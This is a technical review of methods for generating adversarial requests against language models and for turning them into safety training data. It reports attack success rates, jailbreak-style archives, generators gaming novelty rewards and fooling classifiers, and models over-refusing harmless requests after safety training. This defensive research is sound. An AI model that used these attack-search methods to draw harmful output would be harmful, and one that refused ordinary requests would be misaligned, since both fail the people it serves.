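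Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a plain reinforcement learning method, against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024. It reached a success rate of 98.5% by writing almost the same request every time, so its 1,024 requests amount to roughly one training example. When they sent these requests to ten other models, the requests worked 91% of the time on one, a Mistral model, and never on the other nine.

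### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues blame the collapse on two gaps in the objective. Nothing in it encourages the generator to stay random, and nothing encourages it to try a request it hasn't written before. They add a term for each:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The λ_E term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the generator spreads its probability over many requests. The B_i terms are novelty bonuses. One falls as a request shares more word sequences with the generator's earlier requests, and the other falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs.

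In the toy case, suppose each repetition of a kind of request lowers that kind's reward by 0.01. After ten requests of the first kind, the first and second kinds have the same reward. After 20 of the first and ten of the second, all three kinds have a reward of 0.8, and from then on the generator gets the most reward by rotating among them.

Hong and colleagues first tested this with GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, as both generator and target. The generator added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it offensively. The novelty bonuses produced about as many successes as plain reinforcement learning, with much more variety in wording and meaning. A rival method that rewarded variety in the target's replies did not make the requests more varied. Against Dolly-7B, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions, the bonuses increased both variety and the number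 of successes.

Those targets had little or no safety training, and the method seems to work less well against models with more. Hong and colleagues report that they also drew offensive text from a Llama 2 model with safety training. But when Lee and colleagues ran a version of the method against Llama-2-7b-chat, no request scored above 0.2 for harm. The two groups used different harm classifiers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

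A plausible reason for the failure is that fixed novelty weights have to suit both resistant and easy targets. If the target refuses everything the generator tries, the harm term is close to zero for every request, and only the novelty terms distinguish one request from another. The generator's requests then get steadily more varied but no more effective. If the target is easy, the same weights may be too small to stop the generator from repeating its first success.

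The generator can also exploit the bonus. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2025) reports this problem with the embedding bonus, which compares each request with the average of all earlier ones. As the history grows, one more request hardly changes the average, so the generator can keep collecting the reward by repeating an outlier.

Suppose the history holds 1,000 requests and an odd one has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. After 50 copies of the odd request are added, its average similarity to the history is still only 0.14. A request on a new topic whose similarity to the original 1,000 is 0.5 would look much less novel. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each request with only its k nearest neighbours in the history. If k is 10, the odd request reaches the maximum similarity of 1 after ten copies, so further copies no longer count as novel.

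### Treating harm as a threshold

Zhao and colleagues also question whether the generator should maximise harm at all. A classifier's score expresses how confident it is that a reply is unsafe, which isn't the same as how bad the reply is. A request that scores 0.96 is hardly better training material than one that scores 0.83, and a person might well rank them the other way round. DiveR-CT therefore turns the harm score into a condition:

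$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] \ge d.$$

V contains the novelty, entropy and naturalness terms, and the developer chooses the threshold d. A second condition limits gibberish. With d at 0.75, all three kinds of request in the toy case pass, so the generator gains nothing by producing more of the first kind and can vary its requests.

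During training, the weight on each condition rises while the generator falls short of it and drops once the generator meets it, which addresses the problem of fixed weights. Zhao and colleagues report that the older novelty method lost most of its success rate against safety-trained Llama models, much as Lee and colleagues found, while the new method could hold the rate near a chosen level. They also report that it produced more varied prompts than earlier methods at several success rates.

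The condition applies to the average score, so a generator can meet a threshold of 0.75 with three requests that score 1.0 and one that scores 0. A developer still has to test every request and drop those that the target refuses.

### Giving each kind of request its own slot

With novelty bonuses and thresholds, the generator has to discover what kinds of request exist. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) fixes the kinds beforehand. It sets up an archive with 100 slots, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten styles (classes of jailbreak tactic). Each slot holds one request, and the method searches for the best request for each slot separately. In the toy case, the second kind of request never competes with the first, so the first can't crowd it out.

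The search needs no training. It repeats four steps:

1. A program picks a stored request at random, then chooses a different slot to improve, favouring slots whose current request works poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the request to fit the chosen slot's category and style. The program discards the result if it is too close to the original.
3. The target replies to the new request.
4. A judge model compares that reply with the reply to the slot's current request. Whichever request drew the more harmful reply keeps the slot.

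After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 requests worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged the replies and agreed with human judges 81% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 83% of the time.

A request that works for one harm is often a good starting point for another. Samvelyan and colleagues got better results when they rewrote requests from one slot to fill another than when they wrote each request from scratch or only rewrote requests within their own slot.

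This archive is a coverage grid in which each cell keeps the request that the target model handles worst, so a developer who has already planned a grid can reuse that grid here. The program treats a rewritten request as belonging to the cell it was written for, but a careless rewrite could still be about the old subject. Samvelyan and colleagues partly checked this with a second measure, which counts a success only if the reply violates the cell's own category, and got similar results.

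The other limit is size, since one run yields 100 requests. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes a variant that produces a larger set by keeping every request above a quality threshold instead of one per slot. The extra requests add no new categories or styles.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues replace the objective instead of adding to it. They train the generator as a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a method designed to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward, as in the second and third rows of the toy table. Their reward for a request x is

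$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful} \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first factor is the classifier's probability that the reply is harmful, averaged on a log scale over several replies and raised to the power 1/β. Setting β to 0.1 gives the tenth power used in the toy case. The second factor is the request's probability under the original language model, raised to the power 1/γ, which keeps the text natural. Because the factors multiply, a request needs to score reasonably well on both.

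The generator learns by minimising the trajectory-balance loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \Big(\log Z + \sum_{t} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log R(x)\Big)^2,$$

where x_t is the t-th token of the request and Z is a number learned during training that stands for the total reward of all possible requests. The sum is the log of the probability of writing the whole request. The loss is zero when that probability equals R(x)/Z, which is the request's fair share.

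In the toy case, Z is 2.7. A generator that always writes the first kind of request has a loss of (log 2.7 + log 1 − log 1.0)², or about 0.99, even though it earns the highest available reward. The loss reaches zero only when the share of the first kind drops to 37%. The essential difference from reward maximisation is that maximisation never penalises a generator for repeating its best request.

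The loss can also be calculated for any request, whoever wrote it, so the generator can keep learning from rare successes that it found earlier and stored.

β and γ are hard to set. If the harm factor dominates, the generator drifts towards odd text that happens to fool the classifier, and if the naturalness factor dominates, it writes fluent requests that don't draw harmful responses. The GFlowNet alone did badly against safety-trained targets, where successes are scarce, with only 11.6% of its requests working on Gemma-2b-it.

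Lee and colleagues therefore add a smoothing stage. They keep every request from the first stage that passes thresholds for harm and naturalness, then train the original language model to imitate them all equally. The success rate on Gemma-2b-it rose to 85.2%. As in DiveR-CT, differences in score above a threshold no longer count.

They also tested whether a method using novelty bonuses could collect the requests, this time against Llama-2-7b-chat. They measured variety by the average cosine distance between pairs of requests, which is higher when the requests differ more in meaning. The novelty-bonus method scored 0.85 but found no effective requests, so there were none to train a generator on. The GFlowNet collected 9,021 requests, and a generator trained on them had a success rate of 62.7% with a variety score of only 0.68, so the variety score alone was a poor basis for choosing between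 the two methods.

Requests written with Gemma-2b-it as the target also worked on the ten other models, with success rates of 23% to 77%, compared with 8% to 27% for requests that a model wrote after seeing a few examples. A developer can therefore learn something about a larger model by searching against a small one.

### Counting distinct successes

GFlowNet training can itself be unstable, partly because Z is so hard to estimate. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, remove Z by comparing requests in pairs:

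$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \Big(\log \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log \frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big)^2.$$

In the toy case, the generator only has to learn to write the first kind of request 1.11 times as often as the second and 1.25 times as often as the third. Training no longer requires the total, and Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal generator stays the same. Their training also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since such a small difference may be noise. They replace the naturalness factor with a filter that gives zero reward to any request whose least likely words are too improbable.

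They compared several methods on a small target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 1,024 requests from each method. To count distinct successes, they grouped successful requests whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.7 and counted the groups. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 91.7% | 3 |
| Novelty bonus | 36.8% | 4 |
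| Rainbow Teaming, repeated runs | 66.1% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |
| Untrained generator shown a few examples | 2.5% | 21 |

Kwon and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, on one small target model, and the counts depend on the 0.7 cut-off, but the gap between methods is still large. Even the best method's roughly 950 successes fell into 134 groups, so it produced about seven versions of each idea on average. The GFlowNet produced more than 50.

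In the last row, an untrained generator succeeded only about 26 times, but those successes fell into 21 groups, slightly more than the GFlowNet's 960 successes did. If the developer needs distinct failures, a low success rate isn't necessarily a problem, provided that writing and testing requests takes few resources.

The naturalness rule seems to matter more than the loss. With the original reference-model factor, the standard loss yielded 14 distinct successes and the pairwise loss yielded 20. Replacing that factor with the filter raised these counts to 67 and 108. Without a naturalness rule, neither loss yielded any, because the classifier gave gibberish a moderate harm score and the generator learned to produce it.

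### Different wording but the same harm

A count of groups can still miss gaps in coverage, because many distinct requests may concern the same harm. Yun and colleagues found this when they sorted requests with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 11 harm categories, even though cosine distances had suggested that the requests were varied. In the examples they print for one target, all the GFlowNet requests are about finding where someone lives, and all the novelty-bonus requests are about weaknesses in computer networks.

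The smoothing stage cannot correct an imbalance among the stored requests. It weights each request equally, rather than each kind of request, so if the first stage stores 9,000 requests about privacy and ten about fraud, the final generator will learn to write almost entirely about privacy.

Yun and colleagues address this by changing the target model during the search. After each round, they fine-tune the target to refuse the requests found so far, reset the generator to its original state, and start again. In the toy case, the first kind of request gets no reward after round one, so the generator has to find the second. They pool the requests from all rounds at the end. Variety stopped increasing after about five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the running time.

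This search produced requests in 6 of the 11 categories, a clear improvement on one, but the evidence is a table of examples and some plots, with no count of requests per category. Some of the examples are also doubtful. One asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier labelled as specialised advice. Another, for a different target, asks about Spain's laws against attacking people. A model trained to refuse such questions would be less useful and no safer. Once the easy failures are gone, the generator may start producing requests that the classifier mislabels, and these can look like new coverage.

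Another approach is to choose the subjects before the search starts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel and colleagues first generate a varied list of goals, each with its own success criteria. They then train the generator to meet whichever goal it receives. A request about privacy gets no reward when the goal is fraud, so the generator can't drop a subject because another is easier. A harm taxonomy could supply the goals.

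### Narrowing within a single subject

Even when the subjects are fixed, the generator can still approach them all in the same way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in three training runs, with Qwen2.5-14B as the generator and Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, as the target. The generator wrote eight requests for each of 26 harmful goals, and Tava tracked the average distance between requests for the same goal. The generator was rewarded only for success, and after every second generator update, the target trained on some of the successful requests.

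After 24 updates, the spread within each goal had dropped by 37–39%. The first-try success rate against the original target had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%, and the share of near-duplicate requests had risen from at most 4.5% to 13–21%. One family of framings accounted for 63% of successes near the end, although it appeared in none of the untrained generator's 20 successes.

Some of this is because requests got longer during training, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only requests of similar length, the loss of spread was 28% to 32%. The stopping point depended partly on interim results, which makes these figures look more certain than they are. Still, all three runs showed a loss of spread, an effect that an earlier Microsoft study had also reported.

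Diversity declined here even though the target kept changing, as the target in *Active Attacks* also did. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), finds that updating the target delays the decline, but that diversity ends up at a similar level with or without updates. Yun and colleagues reset the generator each round, while Tava did not. Tava's target also learned from at most 64 successful requests per round. The reset may be the more important factor, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

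A generator can be both successful and varied if it produces several kinds of request that the target model answers. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that the more successful of its trained generators were also more varied, although successful requests from an untrained Qwen3-8B were slightly more varied than those from the best trained generators.

### What the search costs

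Training a generator takes a lot of compute relative to the number of requests it yields. With Llama-2-7b-chat as the target, Lee and colleagues needed nearly 42 hours for the GFlowNet stage and two more for smoothing, while the novelty-bonus method took more than four days. All the reinforcement learning stages used nearly 80 gigabytes of GPU memory. Yun and colleagues needed about 24 hours with a much smaller target. The developer also depends on a classifier, and the generator has thousands of chances to find its mistakes.

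The simpler option is to write requests from a taxonomy, send each one to the target, and keep the successes, meaning those that draw a harmful reply. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the untrained generator's planned requests succeeded 2.5% of the time. Tava's generator wrote 36,864 requests per run during training, and the same number of planned requests would yield about 920 successes at that rate. Tava's runs yielded between 6,000 and 12,000, but many of them were alike. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that writing requests from a taxonomy can compete with training a generator whenever the target fails on a few per cent of requests.

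Evidence from a related problem, instructions hidden in documents that AI agents read, points in the same direction. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that working through a taxonomy cost less per attempt than three other automated methods. They also warn that surface edits can inflate distance-based diversity scores.

Search becomes worth the effort as the target gets safer, because it uses each success to guide later attempts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the same 36,864 requests would yield about 37 failures, probably concentrated in a few categories. Most published experiments used targets with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so how well these methods work on the strongest current models is less certain.

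A sensible order is to fill the coverage grid first by writing requests directly, then test every request on the target and record the failure rate for each category. An archive search can then look for more failures in the categories that have few, since it needs no training and keeps the grid's labels. Training a generator is a last resort for categories where the archive search also finds little. Each category should have its own quota so that an easy one can't use up the whole budget.

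Successful requests are worth storing even after the target has learned to refuse them. When Lee and colleagues moved to a new target, they avoided another long search by rescoring the requests saved from the earlier one and repeating only the smoothing stage. The resulting generator succeeded much more often on the new model than the original generator had.

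## Filtering the requests and pairing them with replies and harmless look-alikes

A pool of generated requests usually contains harmless questions and many repeats, and sometimes copies of test items. Cleaning removes these, but every step can also remove requests that the set needs. The developer should save every discarded request with its category and the reason for removing it, because the final count doesn't show what is missing.

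### Keeping only the requests labelled unsafe

The first step is usually to run a safety classifier over the pool and keep what it labels unsafe, as Wu and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3. Generators often produce harmless requests, and pairing those with refusals would teach the target model to over-refuse.

The classifier can only apply its own definitions of harm. Llama Guard 3 has a category for elections, but López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, point out that it covers only false information about how elections work, so a request for propaganda aimed at one group of voters falls outside it. A developer who generated 50 such requests could lose most of them and might not notice, because requests about false polling dates would still fill the elections category. *RSafe* (2025), which introduces a competing classifier, describes the same weakness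 in fixed-taxonomy classifiers generally.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 requests about a familiar harm and 1,000 about an unusual one, and the classifier recognises 95% of the first group and 30% of the second. The filter keeps 950 and 300, so an even split becomes roughly three to one. If the developer later uses the same classifier to judge the target model's replies, it will probably miss many harmful answers about the unusual harm too. The measured attack success rate (ASR) will then be too low for the harm that the set underrepresents.

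A second taxonomy does not necessarily fix this. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, a safety dataset for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They had GPT-4o sort requests into eight categories and discarded those that fitted none. They report that the discarded requests were harmless requests and disputed cases, such as political topics that countries treat differently. Requests involving a new kind of harm would also have been discarded.

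Reading a sample of the rejected requests is an easy safeguard. If an unusual harm makes up 2% of them, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one example.

### Removing near-duplicates

Training averages the loss over all the pairs, so 200 versions of one burglary request have about 200 times the influence of a single forgery request. Near-duplicates can also end up in both the training and test data.

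Wu and colleagues compared each new request with those they had already kept, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation. They dropped the new request if its score passed a threshold. This takes more computation as a set grows, since the 26,311 requests in TRIDENT-Core form about 346 million pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues compared a new request only with earlier ones on the same subtopic and point, which takes much less computation but can't catch repeats in different parts of the taxonomy.

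For one of the test sets in *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 20 harmful requests 25 times, then removed requests with a TF-IDF similarity above 0.3 to another. TF-IDF represents each request by its word counts and gives less weight to words that are common throughout the set, so "forgery" counts for more than "how". Only 338 of the 500 requests remained. GPT-4 had repeated itself a good deal, although such a low cut-off probably removed some distinct requests as well.

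They then dropped 21 more requests that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answered without any jailbreak tactic, which left 317. This suited their goal of testing whether jailbreak tactics could overcome a refusal. The same step would harm a training set, which needs the requests that the target model still answers.

Word-based and embedding-based filters make different mistakes, as three mild requests illustrate:

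1. "Write a fake sick note so I can skip work."
2. "Draft a bogus doctor's letter to get me out of my shift."
3. "Draft a bogus doctor's letter for my travel insurance claim."

Requests 1 and 2 ask for the same thing but have only the word "a" in common, so a word-based filter keeps both. An embedding filter should flag them as near-duplicates, but it may also merge request 1 with request 3 because both ask for a false medical document. The set would then lose its example of insurance fraud. A strict word-based filter could also remove that example, since requests 2 and 3 begin with the same five words.

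Wang, Tu and colleagues applied three filters to 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources. They first removed requests that shared a run of words with another request, usually five to eight words depending on the source, then those with a TF-IDF similarity above 0.6, and finally those with an embedding similarity above 0.7. This left 40,961 requests, or 8%. Much of the reduction probably reflects copying among public datasets. But a request had to pass all three filters, so any requests removed by mistake add up across them.

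Cut-offs from one project don't transfer reliably to another, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model and, for TF-IDF, on the other texts in the set. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up collection of factual questions, used an embedding cut-off of 0.77. Its developers then read every case with a TF-IDF similarity above 0.4 before deciding what to remove. The original collection had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which were repetitive in the same way as the attacks that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote from templates.

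A developer can choose a cut-off by reading a few dozen pairs just above and below it. Counting the requests in each subtopic before and after filtering will show whether the filter has emptied any subtopics.

### Keeping test requests out of the training set

Wang, Tu and colleagues also used their three filters to remove training requests that were too similar to a test request, so that the test requests would be new to the model.

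Such a check can miss disguised requests. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, notes that the usual measures of word overlap give a low score when a long text contains all of a short one. If a ten-word training request reappears inside a 200-word role-play in the test set, the two texts share only about 5% of their combined words. *INFUSER* therefore also measures containment, the share of the shorter text that appears in the longer one, which would be 100% in this example.

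Two requests with different wording may become the same sentence when translated. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, split the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into 400 for training and 120 for testing. It translated the training requests and then checked them against the test set again.

Another approach is to reserve whole benchmarks for testing. *Chain of Risk* (2026) built its main dataset from seven public sources and tested on four others, including AdvBench and WildJailbreak. This gives a harder test than a random split, but different sources can still contain the same requests. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) drew 1,973 requests from five benchmarks, and only 1,946 were unique.

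Edited copies are harder to find. *STAR-1* describes the benchmark HEx-PHI as manually refined requests from AdvBench and from the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. A developer who trains on those attacks and tests on HEx-PHI may therefore be testing on reworked training data, so it helps to trace where each public set came from as well as compare the texts.

Test requests from the developer's own generator carry a similar risk. López-Ávila and colleagues made some of their test requests with an earlier version of the pipeline that wrote their training data, and they acknowledge they have not fully checked for near-duplicates between the test requests and the training data. Their results on those requests may therefore look better than they would on requests from elsewhere.

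### Requests that lose their replies

Every request that survives the filters needs a safe reply. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write replies that name the harmful behaviour in a mild tone, show empathy and suggest something constructive. López-Ávila and colleagues instead had the target model, Qwen3-8B, write its own refusals, so that training would not change its usual style.

The researchers wanted the model to refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused only 9.47% of the harmful political requests. To get refusals, they added an instruction to refuse, then checked each reply with WildGuard, a safety classifier that also detects refusals.

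With one attempt per request, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 of 40,293 requests (19.88%). A standard pipeline drops these requests without recording them, as the researchers' own first build did, which leaves a coverage gap. The gap is unlikely to be random, because the model probably most needs training on the requests it answers even when told to refuse.

The paper compares three ways of handling requests for which the model failed to write a refusal. Graft attaches a neutral refusal that the model wrote for another request. This takes little computation and gives every request a reply, but many requests end up with the same stock answer. Escalate retries each failed request in up to four stages, with a stronger instruction to refuse in the later ones. It left 79 requests, or 0.20%, without a refusal. The third method uses Escalate first, then Graft for the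 remaining requests.

After training on the Escalate data for four passes, Qwen3-8B refused 84.75% of the harmful political requests. Its average rate of unsafe replies on three general tests (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although every training request was about politics. But it also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

With over-refusal this high, the drop in unsafe replies is weak evidence that Qwen3-8B had learned to recognise harm. The results also don't establish that recovering the dropped requests made it safer, and López-Ávila and colleagues decline to rank the single attempt and the three repairs. For now, the reason to repair the gap is to keep the planned coverage.

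Strict quality checks on replies can widen the gap between categories. *STAR-1* kept only examples whose replies got full marks from GPT-4o, and some categories had too few of these to balance the final set of 1,000.

### How harmless features come to trigger refusals

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the jump to 74% on XSTest. One of its examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. The deception is harmful, but making a video, endorsing a product and asking for help are not. Training pairs all of these features with a refusal, so the model can learn to refuse when it sees the harmless ones. The researchers call them refusal triggers.

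To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it "legally and securely". The new version also had to be one that GPT-4o would answer. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost its safety training and measured how often it refused these harmless requests.

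Training on harmful requests alone raised the refusal rate from 3.6% to 100%. A model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse everything, so this result is hard to interpret by itself. The more informative test gave harmless examples 80% of the weight in the training loss. The model still refused 71.4% of the harmless versions, but only 45.4% after GPT-4o rewrote them to drop several of the original details. The model therefore refused less often when requests were further from the training data, as the explanation predicts.

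Variety among the harmful requests can't remove these triggers. Suppose 50 harmful requests in a set mention making a video and no harmless request does. A mention of making a video then always predicts a refusal. Adding 500 harmful requests on other subjects doesn't change that, and it introduces hundreds of new details that also appear only before refusals. If 50 harmless requests about making videos are added instead, only half the requests that mention making a video lead to a refusal, and the model has to rely on something else, such as the intent.

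Varying the harmful requests makes any single detail a less useful sign of harm across the set. But if the harmless requests cover quite different subjects, the model can still tell the two groups apart by subject. The harmless requests therefore have to match the harmful ones in subject, setting, format and the kind of person asking.

### Matching harmless requests to harmful ones

Xue and colleagues turned the harmless versions into training data. They compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, each combined with the same harmful requests. For the Llama 3 model, the results on six of their tests were as follows:

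| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Koala (ordinary questions) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, JailbreakBench (harmless half) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusals, OR-Bench (hard look-alikes) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refusals, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| ASR, SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| ASR, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

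The matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal with about a ninetieth of the harmless data, but they made the model modestly less safe. The model still refused more than half of the look-alikes on two tests.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse nearly every school mathematics problem, so something seems to have gone badly wrong with the Alpaca version. Xue and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify replies.

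The trade-off was less favourable with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Matched requests still reduced refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but ASR on SORRY-Bench was 25.3%, compared with 8.2% for Alpaca. Neither version refused any mathematics problems.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the match itself matters. Replacing the matched requests with looser rewrites raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, and to 60.3% with the loosest version. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless data close to the harmful requests works best at keeping the model from refusing ordinary requests, but makes it slightly more willing to answer harmful ones.

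López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar trade-off with pairs of political requests. They wrote two new versions of each harmful training request, one still harmful and one harmless but on the same subject. One test pair contains a harmless question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy and a harmful request for an argument that its enforcement was malicious. They added about 5,000 of the harmless versions to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

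Refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16% (about 443 fewer), while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72% (about 64 fewer). This trade-off may be acceptable for political persuasion but not for weapons, where an answer can do more damage.

Matching a harmless request to each harmful one also didn't reduce refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In a related comparison with a longer training run, adding the harmless versions cut refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest, which includes such requests, stayed at 13.2%.

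For the harmless look-alikes, the researchers generated a separate set of 11,955 prompts in 18 types, with wording such as "shoot" in a game or "liquidate assets" in finance. Adding this set to refusal-only training reduced refusals on XSTest. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how this affected unsafe replies, so it is unclear whether the model became less safe. Nearly half of the prompts play on double meanings or figures of speech, while 11 of the 18 types have 110 or fewer prompts each. A coverage grid would therefore be useful for the harmless prompts too.

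The source of the harmless replies also seems to matter. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced replies from an outside dataset with ones Qwen3-8B wrote itself, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and unsafe replies rose modestly. But they also checked only the new replies, so either the new source or the checking could explain the result.

A developer can also address this problem by filtering the harmful requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) drew its pool of test requests from 161,430 disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak. In each round of selection, the researchers used a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests by their words alone, then kept the half of the harmful requests that it separated least well. The same procedure could produce a training set in which individual words reveal little about harm. It would also discard plainly worded harmful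 requests, so it suits only part of a set.

The earlier cleaning steps can also remove useful harmless prompts. A harmful request and its harmless look-alike share most of their words, so removing duplicates across the whole set may delete one of each pair. Removing duplicates within each group separately is safer. A classifier that relies on keywords will also throw out the most dangerous-sounding harmless prompts, which are the most useful for preventing over-refusal.

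Harmless requests can also end up without a usable reply. López-Ávila and colleagues dropped 63 of their dangerous-sounding prompts because Qwen3-8B gave no acceptable answer, and Wang, Tu and colleagues kept 915 of 1,000 harmless variants after checking the replies for safety, reasoning and willingness to help. The model had probably wrongly refused some of the dropped prompts. Graft can't supply the missing replies, because an answer has to fit its question, so the developer needs to try again or have another model write the reply.

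## Measuring the diversity of the set

Diversity scores compare the requests that remain after cleaning by their wording, their meaning or the harm categories they cover. The number of requests alone gives little idea of how much they differ.

Different diversity scores can rank the same sets differently. In *SELF-FOVEATE*, Li, Lu and Zhao (2025) scored questions from four automatic methods and human-written questions from HotpotQA, a public question-answering test. The human questions were the most varied in wording, scoring 0.63 against 0.37 to 0.61 for the generated ones. But on a score based on embeddings, three of the four generated sets scored higher than the human questions.

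*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates diversity into three properties: variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly it fills them) and disparity (how different the categories are). A set of prompts about burglary, shoplifting and pickpocketing can have the same variety and balance as one about burglary, forgery and defamation, but it has less disparity.

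### Wording

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{\text{number of distinct words}}{\text{total number of words}}.$$

A high ratio of distinct words to total words means the set repeats few words. The ratio falls as a set grows, because common words keep recurring while new ones become rarer. Suppose 1,000 requests contain 20,000 words, 3,000 of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.15. Another 1,000 requests of the same kind might double the total but add only 1,000 new words, which lowers the ratio to 0.10 even though the set now covers more.

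Averaging the ratio over short windows of equal length removes this effect, but it misses repetition between requests that are far apart in the file, because a window of 50 words holds only two or three requests.

N-gram entropy uses sequences of n words:

$$H_n = -\sum_{g} p(g)\,\log p(g),$$

where p(g) is the share of all n-word sequences in the set that are the sequence g. A high value means that no group of phrases dominates. With n = 1 it mostly reflects vocabulary, and with n = 3 or 4 it picks up stock openings such as "write a step-by-step guide". It tends to rise as a set grows, because more text brings more distinct sequences.

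Self-BLEU measures how far each request overlaps with the others. BLEU scores a text x against a group of reference texts R, and Self-BLEU averages the scores over all N requests in a set X:

$$\text{BLEU}(x,R) = b\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}(x_i,\,X\setminus x_i).$$

Here p_n is the share of the request's n-word sequences that also occur in the references, and b is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. A higher Self-BLEU means more repetition and less diversity. Some papers, such as Li and colleagues', reverse the scale.

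Papers also differ in what they compare. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a version of the score that uses all earlier requests together as references, while *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes one that compares texts in pairs. When the references are pooled, the score gets worse as the set grows because each request has more chances to match something. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same version.

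A quicker alternative is the compression ratio, the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested this and other measures on six language models' summaries of 500 news articles. The compression ratio agreed closely with most of the slower word-sequence measures, but only weakly with Self-BLEU.

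The same test showed how much length affects the compression ratio. Summaries written by people had a ratio of 2.28, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4 and 2.72 for StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries. But the original articles, also written by people, had a ratio of 2.62, apparently because they averaged 452 words and the human summaries only 52. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, the models' summaries still scored as less diverse.

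Like a word-based duplicate filter, all these measures count synonyms as variety, so a generator can improve every wording score by swapping in synonyms without adding any new harms.

### Meaning

Measures of meaning usually start from embeddings. According to Su and colleagues, the most common is the mean pairwise cosine distance,

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big),$$

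where e_i is the embedding of request i. It is 0 when all the embeddings point the same way and close to 1 when most of the requests are unrelated.

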